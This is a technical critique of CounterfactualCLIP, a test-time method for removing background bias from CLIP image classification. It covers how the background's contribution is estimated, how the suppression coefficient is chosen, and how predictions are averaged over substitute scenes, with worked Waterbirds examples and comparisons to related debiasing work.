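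Peng and colleagues also change the quantity being predicted partway through the proof. They start with the vector of the whole image and condition on a patch being background. But for one fixed picture, the image vector is fixed, so its mean is the same whichever patch one considers. To reach the formula for b, they replace the image vector with the contribution of a randomly chosen patch. The theorem then establishes only that b is close to the contributions of the background patches. The subtraction needs b to be close to the vector CLIP would compute for the same scene without the bird, which the theorem doesn't establish.

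Peng and colleagues acknowledge that linear averaging may miss some spatial interactions. In their heatmaps of NICO pictures, the object vector covers the object more fully than CLIP's ordinary vector does. These heatmaps support the object vector but provide little evidence about whether the background vector gives the right scores.

### Testing the estimate on pictures without the object

The most direct test would compare the background vector with pictures that don't contain the object. Waterbirds suits this test because its backgrounds are photographs from Places, so the original scenes exist without the birds. CounterfactualCLIP already encodes other photographs from Places in a later step, so the test would add little computation.

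For each test picture, a researcher would run CLIP on the original scene, without the bird, and record the margin by which it favours "waterbird" over "landbird". The researcher would then compute the same margin from the background vector of the picture with the bird. If the method works well, the two margins should be nearly equal, not just correlated. For example, if the estimated margins were consistently half the true ones, they would rank the scenes perfectly, but the method would subtract too little.

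Two simpler estimates would serve as baselines for the background vector: the vector of the whole picture, and the average vector of all scenes of the same type. The background vector should come closer to the truth than either. If it did no better than the whole-picture vector, the method would not have separated the bird from the background. If it did no better than the average vector, the method would have captured the type of scene but nothing specific to the picture.

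Pasting many birds onto the same scene would test for mixing between patches. The true context-only score is the same in every picture, so any change in the estimate must come from the bird or from the part of the scene it covers. A control could cover the same area with similar water instead. If scenery that resembles a class is a problem, the estimate would fall furthest below the true lead in the scenes that CLIP most strongly associates with waterbirds.

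*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) presents a related measure of how much a vision transformer relies on foreground and background. It defines counterfactual versions of each and compares the resulting predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This would give a useful summary across many classes, but the divergence has no sign, so a background vector that favoured "landbird" too much could get the same value as one that favoured "waterbird" too much, even though subtracting them would push the prediction in opposite directions. The comparison of leads would distinguish the two vectors.

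## Subtracting the context-only score and setting the strength

Once a method has estimated the context-only score, it subtracts a multiple of it from the score for the whole image:

corrected score for class c = S(image, c) − k × S(context, c)

The suppression coefficient k sets the strength of the correction. At k = 0 the classifier's scores don't change, and at k = 1 the method subtracts the whole estimate, which gives the total direct effect. In CounterfactualCLIP, S(context, c) is the match between the background vector and the description of class c.

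### Two birds over the same water

Suppose two photographs, one of a landbird and one of a waterbird, have the same water background, with context-only scores of 18 for "landbird" and 21 for "waterbird". The numbers are invented but use CLIP's usual scale, where a cosine of 0.24 becomes a score of 24. The landbird photograph scores 24 for "landbird" and 25 for "waterbird". The waterbird photograph scores 23 for "landbird" and 24.5 for "waterbird".

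| k | Landbird photo ("landbird", "waterbird") | Prediction | Waterbird photo ("landbird", "waterbird") | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24, 25 | Waterbird (wrong) | 23, 24.5 | Waterbird (right) |
| 0.4 | 16.8, 16.6 | Landbird (right) | 15.8, 16.1 | Waterbird (right) |
| 1 | 6, 4 | Landbird (right) | 5, 3.5 | Landbird (wrong) |

The water alone gives "waterbird" a 3-point lead, so a correction of strength k reduces that class's lead in each photo by 3k points. In the landbird photo, "waterbird" leads by 1 point, so the classifier becomes correct once k exceeds 1/3. In the waterbird photo, the lead is 1.5 points, so the classifier becomes wrong once k exceeds 1/2.

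In general, let the image margin M be the lead of the class that the context favours, measured on the whole image, and let the context margin C be the same class's lead on the context alone. After the correction the lead is M − kC, so the prediction changes when

k > M / C

M/C is the smallest coefficient that corrects the error when the context is misleading, and the largest that keeps the right answer when the context is helpful. A single coefficient works for a whole collection only if it is above every such minimum and below every such maximum, and often no such value exists. For example, another landbird over the same water might score 23.2 and 25. It would need a coefficient above 0.6, but the waterbird photo needs one below 0.5.

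In theory, k = 1 should work for every image. If the context-only score were exact, M − C would be the object's contribution to the lead, and the classifier would be right whenever the object favoured the right class. In the waterbird photo, M − C is −1.5, so either the method has overestimated the water's effect or the bird is so hard to make out that the classifier could not identify it without the water.

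With more than two classes, whenever increasing k changes the prediction, the new class has a lower context-only score than the previous one. At a very large k, the classifier picks the class that fits the background least, regardless of the object.

### Varying the strength between images

One response is to correct some inputs more strongly than others. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for social stereotypes in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, as when a search for "a photo of a doctor" returns mostly men. They argue that a strong uniform correction distorts queries unrelated to demographic groups, while a weak one leaves the stereotypes in place.

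The method finds the best match for a query, then compares the match's similarity to the query with its average similarity to examples of demographic groups. It corrects for bias only if the first exceeds the second by less than 0.02. With ViT-B/16 and a correction for gender, ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, while three uniform corrections lowered it, with drops ranging from slight to three points. However, the method also adjusts the encoder for each query using scores from the larger ViT-L/14, so the gain may come from the larger model.

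A switch of this kind needs information that the margins do not contain. With two classes, a fixed coefficient already rejects the class the context favours whenever M/C is below k. Both photographs in the example start with the prediction "waterbird" and have the same context margin, so this rule can separate them only by the difference between 1/3 and 1/2. A coefficient that varies between images could do better by using other information, such as how much of the picture is background.

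### What scaling to unit length leaves out

CounterfactualCLIP scales its background vector to length one, so a strip of water and a whole lake can produce the same context-only score. The effect on the subtraction is easiest to see if o is the sum of the object patches' contributions and z the sum of the background patches', both before any scaling. CLIP scales the whole image vector too, so the image's score for class c is

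⟨o + z, t_c⟩ / (τ ‖o + z‖)

The background's share of this is ⟨z, t_c⟩ / (τ ‖o + z‖), but the context-only score is ⟨z, t_c⟩ / (τ ‖z‖). The coefficient that removes exactly the background's share is therefore

k = ‖z‖ / ‖o + z‖

An image of a small bird on a large lake might have lengths of 3 for the bird and 4 for the water. If o and z are at right angles, this gives k = 4/5 = 0.8. Under the same assumption, a close-up with lengths of 4 for the bird and 1 for the water gives k = 1/√17, or about 0.24, so a coefficient of 1 would subtract about four times what the water contributed to the close-up's score.

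Full subtraction can penalise the right class for no good reason. One could defend it because the total direct effect compares the picture with an empty lake, whose vector CLIP would also scale to length one. But suppose a bird is so blurred that it favours neither class, yet contributes enough to the image vector to halve the water's share. The water alone would give "waterbird" a lead of 3, which now shrinks to 1.5, as in the waterbird photo above. Subtracting 3 gives "landbird" a lead of 1.5, although nothing in the picture favours a landbird. With k = 0.5, the two classes would tie.

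The method already computes the token contributions, so it could calculate this ratio for every image without labels or training. Peng and colleagues do not report trying this. Any error in separating object patches from background patches would also affect the ratio.

### Subtracting scores or probabilities

To justify subtracting scores instead of the probabilities in their definition of the total direct effect, Peng and colleagues note that the sigmoid function always increases, and conclude that the order of the classes stays the same. This is true of single scores but not of differences between them:

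| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Image score | 6 | 1 |
| Context-only score | 3 | 0 |
| Difference between scores | 3 | 1 |
| Image probability | 0.998 | 0.731 |
| Context-only probability | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| Difference between probabilities | 0.045 | 0.231 |

Using scores favours class A, while using probabilities favours class B, because the sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat at high scores. A three-point difference near the top of the scale therefore changes the probability less than a one-point difference in the middle.

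At k = 1, the two rules always agree if one class has both the higher image score and the lower context-only score. They can disagree if one class has the higher score on both. The correction is meant for this second case, where the context favours the class that the classifier has picked.

Peng and colleagues also use scores because probabilities saturate, which is a sound reason. At CLIP's usual scale, the sigmoid of 18 is about 0.99999998, and the sigmoids of 21, 24 and 25 are even closer to one. Subtracting the context-only probability gives about 0.000000015 for "landbird" and 0.0000000007 for "waterbird" in both photographs. Almost all of each difference comes from the context-only score, so the rule would choose the class that fits the water least. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, all these probabilities round to exactly one and the classes tie.

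Softmax probabilities, which add up to one across the classes, offer a version that does preserve the order. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the score minus a constant that is the same for every class. Subtracting logarithms therefore ranks the classes exactly as subtracting scores does, and amounts to ranking them by

P(c | image) / P(c | context)^k

For the landbird photo at k = 1, this gives 0.27 / 0.05, or about 5.7, for "landbird" and 0.73 / 0.95, or about 0.77, for "waterbird". The logarithm of their ratio is 2, the same lead as in the table of corrected scores.

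### How sensitive CounterfactualCLIP is to the coefficient

Peng and colleagues normally set the coefficient to 1. When they varied it on Waterbirds for all four of their CLIP models, accuracy rose until the coefficient reached a moderate value, typically between 0.5 and 1.5, and then fell slightly. They attribute the fall to the loss of useful signals, which fits the waterbird photo example.

Such a wide range suggests that users need not set the coefficient precisely, but the test used the complete method, which also averages the prediction over other backgrounds. The corrected score for the original image usually makes up only 20% to 40% of the final score, so the complete method may tolerate a poor coefficient better than the subtraction alone would.

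The test also measured overall accuracy, which can stay level while accuracy rises for some groups and falls for others. Nearly four in five Waterbirds test pictures show landbirds, so errors on waterbirds have little effect on overall accuracy. With the smallest model and backgrounds described in text, the complete method raised overall accuracy from 65% to 84%, while accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 94% to 80%.

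### An earlier case: common and rare classes

Five years earlier, *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (Tang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) used a similar subtraction in image classification. It applied the total direct effect to datasets in which a few classes have most of the pictures. The misleading influence there is a general bias towards common classes rather than the background. Tang was also the lead author of the scene-graph method described earlier.

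Tang and colleagues' main dataset, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training pictures each, and its validation and test sets are balanced across classes. They argue that a network trained on such imbalanced data gives every picture's feature vector x a component that points towards the common classes. They estimate this direction, d̂, by keeping a running average of the feature vectors during training and scaling it to length one. In their causal graph, the component along d̂ is a mediator between the features and the prediction.

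At test time they compare the ordinary score with the score that the component along d̂ would produce by itself. For class i with weights w_i,

TDE_i = τ × [ w_i · x / ((‖w_i‖ + γ) ‖x‖) − α × cos(x, d̂) × (w_i · d̂) / (‖w_i‖ + γ) ]

Here α is the strength of the subtraction, τ sets the scale of the scores, and γ is a small constant. The method applies the formula to each half of the feature vector and averages the results.

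The factor cos(x, d̂) makes the subtraction larger for an image whose features point more towards the common classes. The method therefore keeps the kind of size information that CounterfactualCLIP loses when it scales the background vector.

The subtraction multiplies the component along d̂ by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 removes the component completely, which gives the total direct effect. On ImageNet-LT, however, Tang and colleagues use α = 3, which reverses the component and doubles its size. The method then replaces the lean towards common classes with a lean away from them.

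The table shows accuracy (%) on the test pictures, with classes grouped by their number of training pictures:

| ResNeXt-50 network | More than 100 | 20 to 100 | Fewer than 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1 | 38.4 | 8.9 | 45.0 |
| Modified training, no subtraction | 67.9 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 48.6 |
| Modified training, with subtraction | 62.7 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |

The modified training mainly normalises the features and weights. The subtraction then more than doubled accuracy on rare classes but lowered it by about five points on common ones. On the smaller datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the subtraction helped more when class sizes were more unequal. On CIFAR-10, it added 8.9 points when the largest class had 100 times as many pictures as the smallest, and 1.7 points when it had 10 times as many.

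Tang and colleagues attribute the lean to momentum, a standard technique in which each training update carries over part of the previous one. Their results support removing the average direction, but are weaker evidence about where it comes from. In their illustration, 99 examples of one class and one of another produce an average update that leans towards the common class, which would happen even without momentum.

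They chose the strength on the validation pictures, which gave these accuracies (%):

| α | More than 100 | 20 to 100 | Fewer than 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 69.5 | 43.9 | 15.2 | 49.8 |
| 2.5 | 66.2 | 49.8 | 29.4 | 53.3 |
| 3.0 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 32.6 | 53.3 |
| 3.5 | 62.5 | 49.9 | 36.0 | 52.9 |

Raising the strength from 2.5 to 3.5 changes overall accuracy by less than half a point, but common classes lose 3.7 points and rare ones gain 6.6. The choice within this range therefore depends on whether errors on common or rare classes matter more. CounterfactualCLIP's wide range on Waterbirds could hide a similar trade-off between groups.

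The best strength also differs between datasets. Tang and colleagues used 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for CIFAR-100 and LVIS. In LVIS, the network has to find and outline objects of more than 1,200 kinds.

Some classes should be exempt from the correction. A detector needs a "background" class for regions with no listed object, and most regions belong to it, so a preference for it is justified. When Tang and colleagues corrected every class on LVIS, average precision fell from 25.7 to 23.4. It rose to 28.4 when they kept the original probability of "background" and divided the rest among the other classes according to their corrected scores.

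### Choosing the coefficient on held-out pictures

Researchers usually set the coefficient by trying several values on labelled pictures outside the final test set. If they know each picture's group, such as landbird over water, they can choose the value with the highest worst-group accuracy. But most collections label only the object, so researchers often have to rely on class labels.

*Change is Hard* (2023) offers evidence on how to make that choice. It compares rules for deciding when to stop training, using many methods and six datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best available. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, meaning accuracy on the class that does worst, left a gap of only 1.8 points on average, though the gap was 5.0 points on a dataset of celebrity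 faces.

Worst-class accuracy has the same advantage for choosing the suppression coefficient k, though k is a different kind of setting. If a large k makes the classifier get more landbirds right but many waterbirds wrong, overall accuracy may rise because landbirds are more numerous, but accuracy on waterbirds will fall.

Worst-class accuracy still depends on which backgrounds the held-out pictures show. Suppose a coefficient raises accuracy on landbirds over water from 40% to 80% and lowers it on landbirds over land from 90% to 87%. The accuracy on all landbirds then depends on the mix:

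| Held-out landbirds | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Half over land, half over water | 65.0% | 83.5% |
| 95% over land, 5% over water | 87.5% | 86.7% |

On the second set, no subtraction appears to work best. A user who wants the classifier to handle unfamiliar pairings needs held-out pictures with enough of those pairings, even if nobody has labelled which pictures contain them. One way to make such pictures would be to paste birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

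Experiments on Waterbirds are consistent with this. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes a version of its training method that uses no group labels and is tuned for average validation accuracy. The results suggest that this can still give high worst-group accuracy, provided the validation images are representative of the test images.

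The choice of coefficient can be unreliable when there are too few unfamiliar pairings, even if group labels are available. In a group of 20 pictures, one picture changes the accuracy by five points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, with very small groups, validation scores were sometimes not only too optimistic but also misleading about which settings were best. If several neighbouring coefficients do about equally well, one from the middle of the range is safer than the one with the highest score.

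For two classes, the prediction for each held-out picture changes at a known coefficient, M/C. Sorting these values gives the accuracy of each class at every possible coefficient without trying them one by one, and CLIP needs to encode each picture only once.

The strength should be chosen using the classifier's decisions rather than how closely its scores or vectors fit. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related coefficient, which mixes CLIP's text vector for a class with the average vector of a few labelled pictures. The value that minimised the squared error of the mixed vector gave an accuracy 8.5 points below that of the best possible value. About 78% of the squared distance between text and image vectors came from an offset shared by all classes, which changes the error but has little effect on which class the classifier picks.

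The same mistake is possible with subtraction. Suppose someone chose k to make k times the context-only scores fit the image scores as closely as possible. For the landbird photo, this gives

k = (24 × 18 + 25 × 21) / (18² + 21²) ≈ 1.25

The waterbird photo gives about 1.21. Both values mainly reflect that all the scores are around 20, and using either would misclassify the waterbird.

Li and colleagues also found that a few labelled pictures can be enough to choose the mixture, given a suitable criterion. They left each picture out in turn, classified it using an average computed from the others, and chose the mixture that classified the most pictures correctly. Its accuracy was within 0.9 points of that from tuning on the test set. CounterfactualCLIP does not use labelled pictures to build its classifier, so it would not need to leave any out, but the pictures would still have to include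 unfamiliar pairings.

### What goes wrong when the test set sets the coefficient

Tuning on the test set is common in work on CLIP. Li and colleagues note that Tip-Adapter, a widely used method for adapting CLIP with a few labelled images, originally chose its two coefficients by searching on the test set. They also cite a re-evaluation of methods that adapt a model during testing, in which most of the reported gains disappeared once every method had the same opportunity for tuning.

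Group labels can also affect a comparison through validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every method it compares, including methods that train without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists four of its eight comparison methods as needing group labels for validation. Results obtained this way do not show how well a method would perform for a user without those labels.

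Peng and colleagues describe only training and test images for Waterbirds and do not mention using its validation set. They report the best "round" of their experiments without defining a round or explaining how they chose the best one. They also use 270 alternative backgrounds for each ViT-B model, 190 for ViT-L/14 and 90 for ViT-H/14. The default coefficient of 1 gives little reason for suspicion by itself, but the test results may have influenced the choice of round and the numbers of backgrounds.

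The likely size of the resulting error depends on how many pictures are in the worst group. The Waterbirds test set has about 640 waterbirds on each background, so an accuracy of 70% on one of these groups has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If someone tried 20 equally good settings with independent errors, the best would appear about 3.4 points better than it really was. Settings tested on the same pictures share many of their errors, so the exaggeration would probably be smaller. The best version of CounterfactualCLIP for each model raised worst-group accuracy by 27 to 45 points, far more than this exaggeration could explain. Differences of two or three points between competing methods are much less reliable.

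More data would reduce this random error, but not the bias from an unusual mix of pictures. Half of the birds in the Waterbirds test set appear on a background unusual for them, so a strong correction scores well on it. If a birdwatching app receives mostly photographs of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the coefficient that did best on the test set could make the app less accurate.

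## Averaging the prediction over other backgrounds

Subtraction adjusts a score to account for the background in the picture. CounterfactualCLIP also estimates how CLIP would score the same object against other backgrounds, and gives this estimate most of the weight. Peng and colleagues calculate it by mixing the object vector with vectors for other scenes, so they don't need to edit any pictures.

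### Mixing the object vector with other scenes

For each candidate class c, the method takes the object vector o_c and M scene vectors s_1 to s_M, all of length one. It then follows four steps:

1. Mix the object vector with each scene vector, u_m = a o_c + (1 − a) s_m, and rescale the mixture to length one.
2. Score each mixture against the description of c and subtract k times the scene's own score.
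3. Average the results over the M scenes.
4. Blend this average with the corrected score of the original picture.

final score = (1 − λ) [S(v, c) − k S(b, c)] + λ (1/M) Σ_m [S(u_m, c) − k S(s_m, c)]

Here v is the image vector, b is the background vector and k is the suppression coefficient. Peng and colleagues report that a mixing weight a of 0.5 to 0.7 and a blending weight λ of 0.6 to 0.8 work well, and they normally set k to 1.

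Take the earlier photograph of a landbird over water, which had corrected scores of 6 for "landbird" and 4 for "waterbird". Suppose the object vectors score 26 and 24, and there are two other scenes, a lake and a forest. With a = 0.6 and k = 1, and leaving out the rescaling, the scores for "landbird" and "waterbird" are:

| Scene | Scene alone | Mixture | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 18, 21 | 22.8, 22.8 | 4.8, 1.8 |
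| Forest | 21, 19 | 24.0, 22.0 | 3.0, 3.0 |
| Average | 19.5, 20 | 23.4, 22.4 | 3.9, 2.4 |

With λ = 0.7, the final scores are about 4.5 and 2.9, so the classifier correctly chooses "landbird".

### Back-door adjustment

The justification for averaging over scenes comes from back-door adjustment, Pearl's method for estimating the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. A back-door path between a cause X and an outcome Y is one that starts with an arrow into X. Such paths can make X and Y appear related even if X has no effect on Y. If a variable Z blocks all of them and is not itself an effect of X, then

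p(Y = c | do(x)) = Σ_z p(Y = c | x, z) p(z)

Without an intervention, the weights would be p(z | x), the frequency of each scene among pictures of x. The adjustment replaces them with p(z), the frequency of each scene overall.

In the earlier imaginary collection, 90% of albatross photographs show the sea, but only 20% of all photographs do. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of albatrosses over the sea and 50% elsewhere. Its accuracy on the albatross photographs is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. Its adjusted accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%, the accuracy we would expect if someone placed albatrosses in the collection's scenes regardless of where they usually appear.

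Other methods use the same formula. Chen and colleagues' training method averages over contexts in a similar way. *CABIN* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies back-door adjustment to demographic stereotypes in vision-language models.

CounterfactualCLIP changes the formula by giving the selected scenes equal weights, subtracting each scene's own score, and averaging scores instead of probabilities. The last change can alter the prediction. Suppose there are two classes, and "landbird" scores 2 points higher than "waterbird" in two scenes and 5 points lower in a third. On average it scores 0.33 points lower, so averaging scores favours "waterbird". Its softmax probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.01, which average to 0.59, so averaging probabilities favours "landbird".

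### Where the scenes come from

Peng and colleagues tried three sources of scene vectors:

| Source | Candidate scenes | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Places photographs | 50 random photographs from each of about 16 hand-picked categories, up to 800 in all | CLIP's image encoder |
| Other images in the batch | Background vectors of the other test pictures processed at the same time | None needed, since the method has already computed them |
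| Written descriptions | 400 sentences from a language model, such as "A shimmering marsh near a grassy bank at dawn" | CLIP's text encoder |

To make the new scenes differ from the original, a filter then compares each candidate with the picture's object and background vectors and gives priority to candidates that resemble neither. For Places photographs, the method also selects evenly across the categories.

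To save time, the method applies the mixing only to the five classes with the highest initial scores. The others keep their corrected scores from the original picture. This restriction affects only NICO, since the other three test sets have two classes each.

In the batch version, a prediction depends on which other pictures are in the same batch. A test batch from Waterbirds contains a balanced mix of land and water backgrounds, while a batch from an app for photographing seabirds might contain almost nothing but sea. If a user submitted a single picture, there would be no other backgrounds to average over.

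### The average as a single comparison

CLIP's score is linear in the vector being scored, so the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. Before rescaling, the score of one mixture after subtraction is therefore

a S(o_c, c) + (1 − a) S(s_m, c) − k S(s_m, c)

Averaging over the scenes replaces s_m with the mean scene vector s̄:

a S(o_c, c) + (1 − a − k) S(s̄, c)

With k = 1, this becomes

a [S(o_c, c) − S(s̄, c)]

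In the example, 0.6 × (26 − 19.5) = 3.9 and 0.6 × (24 − 20) = 2.4, which match the averages in the table. Averaging over hundreds of imagined backgrounds therefore gives the same result as comparing the object once with a mean scene.

Peng and colleagues subtract the scene's score so that the new scenes don't introduce their own bias. But mixing adds only (1 − a) times that score, so k = 1 − a, or 0.4 in the example, would cancel it. At k = 1, the scene's influence changes sign. The lake favours "waterbird", but the subtraction turns the lake mixture from a tie into a lead of 3 for "landbird". The forest has the opposite effect.

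This reversal creates a problem for the filter, which tends to select land scenes for a bird photographed over water. In the example it would keep the forest and drop the lake, reducing the average lead of "landbird" from 1.5 to zero. The filter would help if k were below 1 − a, but at the reported settings its bias towards unfamiliar backgrounds moves the score back towards the original error. Its other bias, towards scenes unlike the object, may compensate for this.

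Rescaling the mixtures to unit length gives the object more weight in scenes that are less similar to it. If a = 0.6 and the cosine between object and scene is 0.2, the mixture has length 0.78, and rescaling raises the object's weight from 0.6 to 0.76. With a cosine of 0.8, the weight rises only to 0.63. But the average score is still the score of one vector, the mean of the rescaled mixtures, minus k times the score of the mean scene, so individual scenes affect it only through these two means.

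### What the number of scenes does

If the scenes were a random sample, averaging over more of them would only make the mean more precise. Suppose the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" varies across scenes with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the mean lead would be about 0.6 points with 10 scenes, 0.2 with 90 and 0.12 with 270. Accuracy should then rise quickly and level off, with no systematic decline.

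Peng and colleagues tested written descriptions of scenes on Waterbirds and found that accuracy rose as they used more scenes, levelled off, then fell slightly. They suggest that the extra descriptions may be redundant or noisy, and that the filter becomes less effective. Redundancy alone should not harm an average, but a weaker filter is a plausible cause because it changes which scenes are averaged.

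The number of scenes also controls how strict the filter is. On Waterbirds, the scenes used make up 68% of the pool of descriptions for the two ViT-B models, 48% for ViT-L/14 and 23% for ViT-H/14. Peng and colleagues conclude that stronger models need fewer but better scenes. The larger models may instead benefit from a stricter selection. Varying the number of scenes and the share of the pool separately would distinguish the two explanations.

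### Which parts improve accuracy

Peng and colleagues removed components of the method in turn and measured average accuracy on Waterbirds. One reduced version was presumably the one without recombination, because its accuracy was almost the same with all three scene sources on three of the four models. On ViT-L/14, its accuracy varied by about three percentage points, which makes this identification less certain.

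| Version | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 64.88 | 77.20 | 75.65 | 77.55 |
| Random vectors in place of scenes | 65.19 | 59.94 | 77.36 | 69.55 |
| Presumably no recombination | 75.4–75.7 | 79.0–79.6 | 84.1–87.3 | 84.2–84.3 |
| Complete, Places photographs | 79.96 | 86.40 | 91.08 | 88.23 |
| Complete, other images in batch | 81.93 | 85.43 | 90.71 | 87.66 |
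| Complete, written descriptions | 83.69 | 89.47 | 91.94 | 88.70 |

On this reading, recombination adds 3 to 10 points. It accounts for most of the gain on ViT-B/16, while subtraction does on the two largest models. The complete method beat every reduced version, but removing the least useful component sometimes lowered the score by as little as 0.03 points.

With random vectors, accuracy on ViT-B/16 fell to 59.94%, well below plain CLIP's 77.20%. Peng and colleagues conclude that the scenes must be meaningful, but the algebra suggests a more specific explanation. If random vectors point equally in all directions, their average is close to zero, so S(s̄, c) is close to zero for every class. The recombined score is then roughly the object's score alone, without the comparison to a typical scene.

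That comparison works as a fixed adjustment for each class. If CLIP gives "waterbird" a higher score than "landbird" for scenery in general, subtracting the mean scene's score removes this preference from every picture. The average features in the scene-graph method may have had a similar effect on common relations.

Two further tests would show whether the method needs many scenes. One would use the mean of all scene vectors for every image. The other would keep the object's score and subtract a constant for each class. If both matched the full method, the gain would come from the object vector and a class adjustment, so pairing the object with individual backgrounds would be unnecessary.

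### Computing cost

Recombination takes little computation because it needs no further runs of the image encoder. Encoding a picture with ViT-B/16 takes about 35 billion arithmetic operations. Peng and colleagues report that recombining it with 100 scenes adds 2.3 to 3.3 million, less than 0.01%. They produced 100,000 mixtures for 1,000 pictures in under three seconds on a single graphics processor.

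These figures leave out the work of computing the token contributions, which a standard run of CLIP doesn't produce separately. Computing them takes roughly another 2 to 3 billion operations for ViT-B/16. That would bring the extra computation to about 5% to 8% of that needed to encode the picture, which is still small.

The comparison with image editing may overstate how much less computation CounterfactualCLIP needs. Peng and colleagues list almost 4,000 billion extra operations for seven copies made by AugMix, which distorts a picture in various ways. Encoding seven more pictures would take only about 246 billion. They do not explain the difference. But even 246 billion is far more than CounterfactualCLIP needs.

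### Whether a mixture represents the object elsewhere

When a bird is photographed in a forest, branches may hide part of it, the light may alter its colours, and CLIP may encode an ambiguous shape differently among trees. A mixture contains none of these changes. Before rescaling, its score is the sum of an object term and a scene term, so it includes no interaction between them.

The method therefore keeps learned interactions mainly through the original picture's share of the final score. For example, a larger λ reduces the benefit of context that helps CLIP recognise a distant car.

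The object vector may also carry traces of the original background. The back-door formula keeps the object x fixed when comparing class probabilities, but CounterfactualCLIP's object vector changes with the class, so the scores for "landbird" and "waterbird" may come from different parts of the picture.

Peng and colleagues' causal graph also leaves it unclear whether averaging over scenes blocks the unwanted path. Adjusting for the scene blocks the path from object to prediction that runs back through the image and then through the scene. But Peng and colleagues describe the unwanted path as running directly from the image to the prediction. If the image affects the prediction through anything besides the object and scene, such as lighting or camera angle, averaging over scenes leaves that path open.

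*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) introduces the CounterAnimal dataset, which groups real photographs of each kind of animal by background. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of ice bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. As a test, a researcher could mix object vectors from the snow photographs with grass scenes, leave out the subtraction, and check whether accuracy falls by a similar amount. Because the two groups of bears may also differ in pose or distance, pasting the same bears onto both backgrounds would give a cleaner comparison.

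#### Text vectors in place of image vectors

Written descriptions are also a problem because CLIP's text vectors usually have much higher cosines with one another than with image vectors. A description that has a cosine of 0.6 with a class name scores 60 on CLIP's usual scale, while a well-matched picture scores around 30. The score of a mixture then depends heavily on how similar the description is to the class name, which may differ from how CLIP would score a photograph of the scene.

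On NICO, only the top five classes go through these steps, so an offset they share can move them below the other classes. Suppose the correct class has an object score of 30, a mean scene score of 60 and a corrected original score of 10. With a = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, its final score before rescaling is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.6 × (30 − 60) = −9.6. A class outside the top five with a corrected score of zero would rank above it. Since CounterfactualCLIP is highly accurate on NICO, its code may restrict the final choice to the top five or put the scores on a common scale, but the published algorithm includes neither step.

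#### Scenes chosen for the test

The scene lists also depend on knowledge of each dataset. Peng and colleagues picked the Places categories by hand after looking at the backgrounds in the data. Three of the four background types in Waterbirds (lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests) are on the list of replacement scenes. For the written version, the researchers told the language model to cover the environments found in the named dataset.

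The back-door formula requires a distribution of scenes, so it is reasonable to use knowledge of where a classifier will operate. But these tests don't show how the method would perform on pictures from unknown settings. Using a single general list of scenes for all four datasets would test this. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on diverse and representative scenes.

The balance of the list matters as well as its range. The Waterbirds list from Places has eight water categories and eight land categories, but all eight written descriptions printed as examples involve water or wetland. If the full set of descriptions is also mostly water scenes, their average favours "waterbird", and subtracting it lowers that class's score in every image. The results fit this explanation. With the written descriptions, ViT-B/16's accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 64% to 94%,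 but its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 86% to 74%.

### Naming the scene in the prompt

A simpler way to account for the background is to mention it in the class descriptions. An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, first use CLIP to estimate which scene a picture shows. They then compare descriptions such as "a photo of a landbird, on water" and "a photo of a waterbird, on water". Because the first estimate may be wrong, they average over the possible scenes:

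p(c | image) = Σ_z p(c | image, z) p(z | image)

The prediction for each scene z is weighted by p(z | image), so a clear picture of a lake gives nearly all the weight to water. Back-door adjustment would use p(z) instead, which would also give weight to land scenes. When CLIP is overconfident, a temperature setting can flatten the scene probabilities, and values of 3 or 5 usually worked better than 1.

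Naming the scene in the prompt doesn't change the image vector, so the water still contributes to every score. Peng and colleagues nevertheless describe naming the scene as equivalent to intervening on it, and say that it cuts the path from scene to prediction. An intervention would replace the water with something else, whereas conditioning on water adds no information if the picture clearly shows it.

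Their own decomposition of text vectors makes the problem clearer. Suppose the vector for "a landbird, on water" is simply the sum of a landbird vector and a water vector. "A waterbird, on water" contains the same water vector, so it cancels when we compare the two scores:

(t_landbird + t_water) − (t_waterbird + t_water) = t_landbird − t_waterbird

Naming the scene would then have no effect on the decision, apart from small changes when CLIP rescales the text vectors. Any larger effect must come from an interaction in the text encoder. For example, "on water" might make the descriptions of the two birds differ more in what they convey about the birds' bodies and less in what they convey about the surroundings.

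An and colleagues give a better justification. In their causal graph, the class and the scene are independent causes of the image. Once we know that a picture shows water, the water explains the blue pixels, so they no longer suggest a waterbird. This is ordinary conditioning on evidence and needs no intervention. CLIP benefits only to the extent that its text and image vectors reflect this reasoning.

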